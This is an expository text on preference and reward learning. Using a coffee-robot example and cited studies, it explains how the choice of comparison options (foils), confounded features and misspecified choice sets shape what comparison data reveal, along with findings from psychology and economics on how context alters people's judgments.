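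An engineer can include an interaction in the weighted sum by adding the combination ("close and tipping") as a feature with its own weight. The rules about directions still apply, but there are more weights to find. Three features have three possible pairwise interactions, and ten have 45. The coffee robot's five routes yield at most four independent feature differences, enough for the three original weights and one interaction.

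Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that interactions between the prompt and the answer are the normal case for language models. In their example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a preference for the shorter of two summaries may not carry over to stories. If they are right, the prompt's effect does not simply cancel when both answers share the prompt, and a pair of answers that differ only in length shows how people value length for that sort of task.

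### What comparison data recover

In the last example, the robot was fitting a model that did not describe the person. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) asked in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* what such a fit produces. They started from the records, each consisting of a context, a chosen option and a rejected one. The preference information in these records is how often one option beat the other in each pair that people compared.

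The Bradley-Terry model can exactly reproduce those rates only if we can assign each option a positive number so that the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their numbers. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this is possible if winners and losers are independent, meaning that, in a given context, knowing which option won doesn't help predict which one lost to it. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers.

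When no such numbers exist, fitting still gives a result. It finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed rates, counting each pair in proportion to how often people compared it. (Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard score for how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.) The choice of foil therefore also affects the fitted weights. For example, suppose we fit one weight for distance to the answers of the person who minds a close pass more when the cup is tipping. If half the questions are "A or E?" and half are "C or D?", the weight comes out at 2.6. If nine in ten are "A or E?", it comes out at 2.1. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more answers in the same proportions would only increase the robot's confidence in whichever figure it had.

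Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items, using one set of preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and another that did not but had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 when they did not.

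They also warn that the model may fit poorly when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related. An engineer would naturally make minimal pairs this way. Independence guarantees a good fit but isn't necessary for one, so the rates can still follow the model if a person freely chooses between the original and the edited version. The danger is greater when a dataset automatically labels the edited version as the winner, because the original then never wins and the rates no longer describe anyone's choices.

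### Margin and connectivity

According to the same paper, two things determine how quickly a learner ranks new options correctly. One is the *margin*, the gap in reward between the options. If the gap is large, even a rough estimate will rank them correctly. For the same reason, asking about such a pair teaches the learner little about anything else, so the answer adds almost nothing to the information matrix.

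The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the questions cover the differences that will matter later. For any two reward functions the learner might end up with, we can divide their disagreement about the training pairs by their disagreement about the test options. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is zero, two reward functions can agree on every question asked and still disagree about new options.

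For weighted-sum rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$, after adjusting for how the test options vary. Roughly, this is the amount of variation in the direction the questions cover least. If the test options vary equally in all directions, the coffee robot's three questions about A, B and C have a connectivity of 0. Adding "A or D?" raises it to 0.04. Asking three minimal pairs instead (B or E, C or D, and B or D) gives 0.33.

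The connectivity calculation leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, so an engineer can do it before knowing anything about the weights. But connectivity therefore doesn't reflect how predictable the answers are. Replacing "A or D?" with "C or E?" leaves it at 0.04, although each answer to the second question contains 14 times as much information.

Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity by varying the rejected options in their simulation. Choosing them evenly from all 16 items gave a connectivity of 3.3, and favouring slightly worse items raised it to 4.0. It fell to 0.03 when the rejected options were almost always the worst items, and to 0.006 when they were almost always the best. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but raising it improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

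They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets of language-model preferences, and tested every model on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

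HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so they contain few of the contrasts that the test required. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was the dataset used for the test.

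### The choice set as a contrast class

All of this concerns questions with two options on the screen. Jeon and colleagues extended the same mathematics to other behaviour with their idea of *reward-rational choice*, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set. It needs two ingredients. One is the choice set. The other is a *grounding*, a rule that turns each option into something the robot does, because rewards apply only to the robot's behaviour. Pressing the off switch, for instance, stands for the robot staying where it is. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

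$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for and the sum runs over the whole choice set. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

The choice set plays the role of van Fraassen's contrast class. It determines what the behaviour is evidence about, as in the example of the robot and the rug.

| What the person does | Alternatives in the choice set | What the robot can learn about the goal |
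|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths that reach the goal | The other path | Nothing |
| Demonstrates a path around the rug | Every path they could have shown | That reaching it is good |
| Pushes the robot off the rug on its way | Other pushes, after which it still reaches the goal | Nothing |

A demonstration and a push can produce exactly the same path, but only the demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal. Many of the alternatives to the demonstration never get there, whereas the robot would have reached the goal without the push.

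Sometimes the foil exists only in the person's mind. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected path over the actual one, so the robot has to guess what the person expected. Similarly, a robot interpreting an instruction has to consider what else the person could have said. Standing still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would have told the robot to stand still.

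The number of options can matter too. How much a person likes each option can vary from one occasion to the next. Someone in a hurry, for example, might like all three of the coffee robot's quick routes, B, C and D, more than usual. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of such variation, pairwise choices cannot reveal which options rise and fall in appeal together, and it argues for asking people to pick the best of three.

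### Demonstrations, comparisons and the limits of one environment

With a large choice set, one action can provide many comparisons. Someone who demonstrates route A when all five routes are available shows that A is at least as good as B, C, D and E. If the person makes no mistakes, this rules out as many weights as four separate comparisons would. But it doesn't show whether B is better than C, so it doesn't show whether the cup matters more than distance. Further demonstrations would not help, because this person would always demonstrate A.

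*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian and colleagues, compares kinds of feedback by the share of all possible weights that remains consistent with them. The tests used error-free feedback in a small grid world with two features. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and the off switch. Even one demonstration left only a very small share. Comparisons narrowed the range steadily and came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and the off switch stopped narrowing it much earlier because they kept testing similar differences.

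With unlimited feedback, comparisons can convey more than demonstrations, corrections or the off switch. Each use of those methods amounts to some set of comparisons, so a person who can compare any two paths can convey everything the other methods can. Comparisons can also rank two bad paths, or two paths with different starting points, though the researchers have to assume that at least one such ranking adds something new. In the simulations, demonstrations were still ahead at 20 queries, the largest number tested, so only the proof supports the claim that comparisons overtake them. Counting queries also favors demonstrations, because it ignores that they usually take more effort than comparisons and are impossible for some tasks. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request at first and comparisons were better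 for refining what the robot had learned.

No kind of feedback can reveal a difference that the environment never produces. Larian and colleagues prove this by collecting the feature differences between all possible paths in one environment. If another environment allows a difference in some new direction, then some wrong set of weights agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. They construct these weights by adding to the true ones a large enough amount in a direction that makes no difference in the first environment.

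The coffee robot example has this problem. In a kitchen where A, B and C are the only possible routes, no amount of feedback about them can distinguish the weights (1, 2, 3) from (−2, −1, 0). In a kitchen that also allows D and E, a robot with the second set of weights would take E, which is slow and passes too close, instead of A. To learn which weights are right, the robot needs a foil that isn't available in the first kitchen.

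To see how much this matters, the researchers generated 50 layouts in each of two simulated worlds and set ten aside for testing. Their method picks layouts that together make every available contrast possible, then picks feedback within them. Robots taught this way performed perfectly or almost perfectly on the test layouts, while robots given the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen layouts did worse. The method used about five layouts on average for demonstrations, seven for comparisons and nine for the off switch. The method assumes a teacher who already knows the true weights, so the results show what well-chosen feedback can achieve but not how a robot could find the right questions by itself.

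One of the two worlds contained lava, and touching it was by far the worst thing the robot could do. When the feedback came from random layouts, the robot learned more from the off switch than from comparisons, although the off switch is in theory the weakest kind of feedback. Most of the simulated stops came just before the robot entered the lava, so the foil was usually a path through lava. Two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so the robot learned nothing about lava from most comparisons.

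## How a badly chosen foil hides or reverses a value

The foils in the coffee robot's questions can lead it to take the wrong route even when the person answers honestly and has steady values. An engineer who notices the mistake will probably want to collect more answers or give the robot a better *prior*, meaning its starting beliefs about the weights. Whether either helps depends on what was wrong with the foil.

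### A feature that both options share

Suppose the robot asks only "A or B?" and "A or E?". From the answers, it correctly infers a weight of 1 for speed and 2 for distance. But A, B and E all keep the cup upright, so the answers don't change the weight on keeping it upright. Many fitting programs start every weight at zero or penalise nonzero weights, which leaves the robot's estimate of that weight at zero.

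With weights of (1, 2, 0), route C scores 3 and route A scores 2. The robot takes C and spills the coffee, earning a true reward of 3 when it could have had 5.

More answers to the same two questions would leave the cup's weight at zero. A better prior can work, since the robot would choose A if it started with any weight above 1 for the cup. But then the engineer has supplied the value and the answers can't correct it, so the robot would keep taking the slow route even for someone who doesn't mind spills. A robot that keeps a probability distribution over the weights can detect that it has learned nothing about spills, because its range for the cup stays as wide as it was at the start. It can then ask "A or C?".

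Some safety training data for language models has a milder form of this problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in 92,840 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe. In HH-RLHF, 6.6% of the chosen answers were unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected ones were safe, so both answers were safe in at least 80% of the pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected ones were safe, so both answers were unsafe in at least 80% of the pairs. Across both datasets, only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

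A yes-or-no verdict leaves out differences of degree, and people may well have been choosing the less harmful of two harmful answers. And 11.8% is still 10,931 pairs. More data of the same kind would therefore teach a model something about the line between safe and unsafe, but far less than you would expect from the size of the datasets.

### Features that change together

Now suppose the robot already knows that speed has a weight of 1, and asks only "A or D?". The answers show that the weights of distance and the cup add up to 5, but not how to divide the 5 between them. Distance and the cup are *confounded features*, which means nobody can tell their effects apart because they change together across the pairs shown.

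A robot with no reason to favour either would give each a weight of 2.5. It would still rank A first and estimate A's reward correctly. The mistake affects its choice when something blocks route A. B and C then both score 3.5, so the robot picks between them at random, although B is worth 4 to the person and C only 3. Asking "A or D?" another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the total but leave the split to the prior, whether or not the engineer had thought about that prior. A single new question, "B or C?", would resolve the split, because its log-odds depend on the difference between the two weights.

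Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat confounded features as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Researchers can't estimate how a drug affects older patients if no older patient received it. The *positivity* assumption rules this out by requiring every treatment to have some chance of occurring. In preference learning, the treatment is a prompt and the two answers a person sees. No dataset could include every pair of texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing. If it does, and nothing hidden influences both the pairs people see and what they prefer, a learner can predict choices between answers that nobody has compared. Real data often come close to violating this assumption. For example, complete answers tend to be long, so few are both complete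 and short.

To measure the harm from a near-violation, the researchers used UltraFeedback, which includes a score from 0 to 5 for each answer's truthfulness and another for how well it follows instructions. They calculated the preferences from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs. In some sets, the more truthful answer usually followed instructions better too; in others, the two advantages were unrelated. They trained reward models on the texts and the winners, but not the scores. They tested the models on new pairs of the same sort, and on pairs where the correlation was reversed, so that one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

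| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An engineer who tested only on similar pairs would hardly notice anything wrong. The third row is the realistic one, since the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. The correlation explains only part of the eight-point gap in that row. Reversed pairs are harder anyway, because each answer is better at something, and accuracy on them was only 64.5% even without any correlation in training. A correlation of 0.6 lowered that accuracy by about five points.

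More data should help here. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability, because the training sets still contained some pairs that separated the two features. In ordinary regression with two features, getting the same precision as with uncorrelated features takes about 1.6 times as many observations at a correlation of 0.6 and about five times as many at 0.9, while at a correlation of 1 no amount of data is enough.

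Their other experiment includes that extreme. For one part of HH-RLHF, people judged which answer was more helpful. For the other, people wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. The original data therefore don't show how a person interested in helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt. Other researchers had made a version of the dataset with artificial labels for these missing judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used that version and varied how many of those labels the training data included.

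The experiment compared three reward models, each trained on 30,000 examples. The basic model received the person's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each objective. The third also had an adversarial component, which trained the network to discard information about the kind of prompt it was given.

| Share of training examples with a mismatched prompt | Basic model | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
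|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. With no mismatched examples in training, all three models did little better than guessing, though they scored between 64% and 68% on matching cases. The adversarial design works rather like a prior, building in the assumption that the kind of prompt should not affect how a person judges. That assumption did not help on its own, but it helped considerably when a tenth of the examples were mismatched, whereas the basic model gained only one point from the same examples.

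### A foil that nobody would choose

If one answer is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it has the higher reward under any positive weights. Only pairs with a trade-off can show how much truthfulness is worth giving up for better instruction-following. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate that, if the scores were normally distributed, half of all pairs would involve a trade-off when the two advantages were uncorrelated, but only 30% would at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Confounded features therefore also produce lopsided questions, whose answers are easy to predict.

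The coffee robot's lopsided question is "A or D?". Suppose the robot knows the weights of speed and distance and wants to find out whether the weight of the cup is 3 or 6. The person would choose A over D 98.2% of the time if it is 3 and 99.9% of the time if it is 6, so the robot learns almost nothing when they choose A. If it asks "C or E?" instead, the person would choose C 50% of the time if the weight is 3, but only about 5% of the time if it is 6. A single choice of C then multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller weight by about ten.

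If people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, more answers would repair a lopsided question, just slowly. But people also make slips, which distort lopsided questions most. Suppose one answer in ten is a coin toss, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the robot's model makes no allowance for it. The log-odds of A over D then fall from 4 to 2.65. We can calculate what the robot would conclude from unlimited answers to three questions:

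| Questions | Weight of speed | Weight of distance | Weight of cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "A or B?", "A or C?", "A or D?" | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.76 |
| "A or B?", "A or C?", "C or E?" | 0.79 | 1.68 | 2.47 |

When the set includes the lopsided question, the inferred weight on speed is close to zero. Replacing that question with "C or E?" makes all the inferred weights too small, but their proportions are nearly right, and the robot needs only the proportions to choose a route. Coin tosses don't change how often the person picks each route in "C or E?", because the person was already choosing each one half the time.

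More data can't correct the error in the second row of the table, because that row already assumes unlimited answers. But an engineer who knows how often people answer by mistake can include that error rate in the model and recover the true weights.

### Options that nobody gets to reject

An engineer who worries about burns might remove every route that tips the cup before showing anyone the options. That leaves A, B and E, which all keep the cup upright. Without a route that tips the cup as a foil, the robot again learns nothing about how much people dislike spills.

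Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this has happened throughout robotics. Robots usually learn by imitating experts, so researchers filter failed attempts out of their datasets, and companies rarely publish the failures they record. To see the consequences, Tian and colleagues tested three models that score how well a robot in a video is carrying out an instruction. ReWind was trained on successful recordings and on artificial failures made by altering them. GVL uses GPT-5 to assess the video. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained to estimate progress on a task.

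The researchers compared the models' rankings with human ones from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators watch several robot programs attempt the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched the human ones on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects around, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

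In a separate test on the researchers' own equipment, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another video, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The models had learned to reward progress, which usually accompanies success in recordings of successful robots.

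Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's instructions. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks like picking and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious. On the hardest tasks, GVL improved by about 10%, but only when the example also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt.

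These results show that examples of failure help, but are weaker evidence that a lack of failures caused the problem. The researchers did not train the same model with and without failures. They tried the examples on only one of the three models, and took the examples from the same tasks as the test. Tool use may also be harder to judge from a video. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts well without feeling the forces, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

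More recordings of the usual kind would not help, because they would leave out the same behaviour. A better prior is a more serious suggestion. It could come from GPT-5, which may already have seen plenty of accidents on the internet. Tian and colleagues answer that this general knowledge doesn't show which robot behaviour people would mark down, and GVL's poor results support them. The model could also report how uncertain it is, though if it has seen only successes, it can't check how often it approves of failures. Engineers could write explicit rules, such as a penalty for touching the bowl, but it is hard to write enough of them for an unpredictable world.

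A person can reject a dangerous option without anyone carrying it out. For *CHOP* (2026), researchers rotated a robot's recorded paths to either side and had people compare the results in the same camera view, so people could reject paths the robot never took. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people view pairs of "dream" segments generated by a learned simulator. They label each segment as safe or unsafe, and the program works out the preference from the labels.

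The label is useful when both segments are unsafe, because a plain comparison would hide what they have in common. CHOP discards any pair that people mark "both bad", although this mark is the clearest sign that neither path is acceptable. Methods that use imagined failures depend on those failures looking like real ones. Tian and colleagues favour these methods as a supplement to recordings of real failures, and note that simulators still handle complex physical interactions poorly.

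### A foil the person never considered

Unlike the learner in these cases, a robot that learns by watching has to guess which option the person turned down. Suppose the person hasn't noticed route A and knows only B and D. Every morning they send the robot along B because it keeps the cup upright. A robot that assumes they also considered A will conclude that they gave up distance to gain speed, and therefore that speed matters more to them, when distance actually matters twice as much. Each further morning makes the robot more confident in the reversed ranking.

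*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this mistake within the framework of reward-rational choice. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and fails to notice a cheaper, duller packet containing more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

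Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by comparing the person's real choice set with the one the robot assumes. Each class has a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined, and B if only the robot's set contains that option. The number is 1 if the robot's set leaves out some real options, 2 if it includes extra ones, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1 because the letter can only be B if the robot's set includes an extra option. The classification excludes cases where the person does something the robot assumed was impossible, since the robot could detect this and switch to cautious behaviour. The peanuts example and the example of the person who overlooked route A both belong to class B2.

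The experiment used four simulated grids with lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and extra steps. Loss was how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the real choice set, so a negative loss means that the wrong assumption happened to help. Each class had 24 trials.

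| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed choice set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Missing some options, with others added | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Missing some options, with others added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's path. Class B3 had a high average because a few of its trials went very badly, with losses of up to 24.7. The largest loss in class B2 was 1.6.

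Losses in A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and a theorem by Freedman and colleagues explains why. It assumes that the person would choose the same option from either set, and that any pair of sets is equally likely if the person's set and the robot's are swapped. Suppose the person chooses A from a real choice set of A and B, but the robot assumes that C was also available and loses two points as a result. If we swap the sets, the robot sees the same choice but now wrongly leaves out C. The correct and incorrect inferences are also swapped, so the robot gains two points. The average loss over all such pairs is therefore zero.

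Real mistakes are unlikely to balance like this. A robot that can list every route will more often assume too many options than too few, and a person who overlooks the best option will choose a different one. Freedman and colleagues show a more realistic bias in a fifth grid. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending, while the robot assumes they also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person therefore demonstrates a long path through some lava, and the robot badly misjudges their values, with a loss of 0.67.

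The worst case occurs when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, which is possible only in B3. The coffee robot can make the same error. Suppose the person knows only routes D and E and chooses E to keep the cup upright, but the robot assumes they were choosing among A, B and E. Route E is worse than A only because it passes closer to the person, and worse than B only because it is slower. The robot concludes that the person likes slow routes that pass close by. It learns nothing about the person's actual reason, because A, B and E all keep the cup upright.

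Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The benefit they found in A2 is tiny compared with the variation between trials (a standard deviation of 0.49), so the argument depends mainly on avoiding B3. But assuming too large a set caused the error in the peanut example.

Later simulations also suggest that engineers should try to model what people overlook. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a short-sighted simulated person who sees a small reward nearby but not a bigger one farther away. A robot that assumes the person saw both infers the wrong values. In general, such wrong assumptions did far more harm than the irrationality itself. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can produce a large error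 in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, inference improved steadily as the model got closer to how people behaved.

### Tests on real purchases

Economists have studied the same problem for much longer, because shop records show what people bought but not what else they considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, ran an experiment in which they knew which products each student could choose from. 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random selections of ten university bookstore products, at random prices. Products appeared more often when their price was high, and five of the ten appeared less often than the rest. At the end, each student received one of the products they had chosen, plus what was left of $25 after paying for it.

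The researchers estimated the students' preferences from the real choice sets, and then again as if every student had always considered all ten products. The second estimate put the weight of price at about a third of its true size (−0.054 per dollar instead of −0.173), because expensive products had appeared on more screens. It also ranked the five seldom-shown products as the least popular, when four of them were actually the most popular. This is strong evidence against assuming a large choice set by default.

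The estimate's standard error was already only 0.003, so more choices would not have corrected it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about testing language models with an automatic judge that favours long answers, where additional judgments only make the biased estimate more precise.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl largely corrected the price estimate by modeling what people notice. If people consider every product, a small increase in one product's price should raise sales of a second by as much as the same increase in the second's price raises sales of the first. An imbalance suggests that prices also affect which products people notice. Using only the purchases, the model estimated the weight of price at −0.196 or −0.157, depending on the fitting method, both close to the true figure. Its estimates for individual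 products were much less accurate. The test also favored the model, which assumed the same kind of formula that the researchers had used to generate the screens.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, examined how 111,890 American households chose a car insurance deductible, the part of any damage that they would pay themselves, from five options between $100 and $1,000. A low deductible means a higher premium, so choosing one suggests that a household dislikes risk. Earlier studies assumed that each household had considered every option, and often found an implausibly strong dislike of risk. But a household may never have considered the $1,000 deductible because a sales agent didn't quote it.

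Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household had considered at least three of the five deductibles. They estimated that the average household would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. Stronger assumptions gave narrower ranges that did not overlap. The range was $115 to $117 if all choice sets of a given size are equally likely, but $211 to $216 if households are more likely to notice some deductibles than others. Even data on an unlimited number of households would not show which assumption is right. More than three quarters of the households in the data made choices that the model couldn't explain if they had considered all five deductibles.

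The inferred order of people's preferences can also depend on which options they are assumed to have considered. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), a study of breakfast cereal, found that General Mills was more popular than Kellogg in one market under the usual assumption that shoppers consider every brand. When the researchers allowed for shoppers who had not considered every brand, Kellogg was more popular.

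*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of such methods, concludes that researchers need either assumptions about how choice sets form or richer data that reveal the sets themselves. A cautious alternative is to compare a choice only with options that were certainly in the person's choice set. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, by Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, calls these options a "sufficient set". For instance, if the owner of the coffee robot chose B today and E yesterday, they probably know about both routes. These sets must be chosen carefully. Crawford and colleagues (2022) had to correct their formula because it gave wrong estimates for some of the sets they had originally allowed.

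Unlike a shop record, a robot can show the person the foil. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system in which an operator takes over from a robot and, while in control, sees a display of what the robot would have done next. If the operator keeps control, the program treats the displayed actions as rejected and pairs them with what the operator did instead. This is safer than assuming the operator considered every possible movement. But the operator may be too busy steering to look at the display, or may keep control for some other reason.

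A question that lists its options can still have a hidden foil if the person can decline them all. *DeShazo Tourism Infrastructure Survey* concerns surveys that let people answer that they would buy nothing. People who choose that answer may have in mind a real alternative that the survey didn't list, and researchers who ignore this can noticeably misjudge how much people value the options. Similarly, someone who answers "neither" to "B or C?" may be thinking of route A.

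## How the foil changes what people notice and value

So far, the coffee robot's owner has had the same three weights in every question. If people's weights really are fixed, the foil only determines which of them an answer can reveal. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about imaginary products and job candidates. They found that a foil can also change how much weight people give a feature, although some of their best-known results have not held up well.

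### Seeing one option or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one. The difference between the two groups that saw only one dictionary was not significant by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal was (p < 0.001).

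According to Hsee, few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so someone who sees a single dictionary judges it by the condition of its cover. A second dictionary gives them something to compare the number with. In another of his experiments, 112 students said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the more experienced candidate $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only the more experienced candidate offered $26,800, and those who saw only the other offered $32,700.

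If this explanation is right, giving people the missing basis for comparison in some other way should remove the reversal. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Some students also learned that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

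| What students saw | Offer for the player with better sound | Offer for the player that held more discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, and the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, and the usual range | $222 | $177 |

When students were given the range, they preferred the better sound with or without a foil. The foil had mattered mainly because it gave them information.

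Another experiment is harder to explain this way. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. When they saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. People know what $500 is worth, but Hsee and colleagues argue that they can't tell whether it is a good settlement until they see another.

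The basic effect seems reliable. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, call their replication of a similar experiment "mostly successful". In the original experiment, people compared 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup with 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup.

A robot's owner compares two routes when answering a question but lives with one route at a time, so it isn't obvious which kind of judgment the robot should trust. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later. In a 2021 replication, Anvari and colleagues found this effect for differences of quantity, such as an author selling 80 or 160 books, but their overall results were mixed. If the effect carries over to robots, an owner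 who sees two slightly different cup angles side by side may give the difference more weight than they would in daily use.

### Features that are easy to compare

People also give extra weight to a feature when both options have a value for it. In five experiments for *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment* (1974), Slovic and MacPhillamy had people predict which of two students would get better grades at college. Both students had a score for one skill, such as English, and each had a score that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and need for success for the other. People gave more weight to the skill on which they could compare the students directly. Warning them about this did not reduce the effect, and neither did showing them the correct answers and paying them for accuracy.

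In a 1995 study by Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin, people chose between video games and explained their choices. The participants tended to mention features on which both games had a value, rather than features that only one game had. People comparing two answers from a language model may likewise give length more weight than they would if they judged each answer separately, because every answer has a length, but only one of the two may contain a warning or a joke.

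In the Bradley-Terry model, features that are the same in both options cancel, and Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) note that shared properties may be irrelevant to a choice. Experiments by David Houston, Steven Sherman and Sara Baker in 1989 suggest that people do cancel shared features, but that the influence of the remaining features depends on which option people read first. When two options shared their bad features and had different good ones, people tended to prefer the option they read second. When the options shared their good features and had different bad ones, people tended to prefer the one they read first. Apparently they checked the second option's distinctive features against the first option, and paid less attention to the features that only the first option had. The features and the foil are the same in either order, so no set of fixed weights can produce this pattern.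 An engineer can balance out the effect by showing each pair in both orders.

Earlier questions may matter too. *The Role of Expectations in Comparisons* (Ritov, 2000) reports two experiments that varied how often a feature appeared and how often both options shared it. People gave more weight to features they did not expect. Suppose the coffee robot asks "A or B?" fifty times, with the cup upright on both routes, and then asks "A or C?", where C tips the cup. The tipped cup is now a surprise, so the owner's answer may overstate how much they mind it.

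### Decoys

Adding a third option can change which of the original two options people prefer. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this in 1982 with *decoys*, options that are clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other. Adding a decoy made people more likely to choose the option that was clearly better than it.

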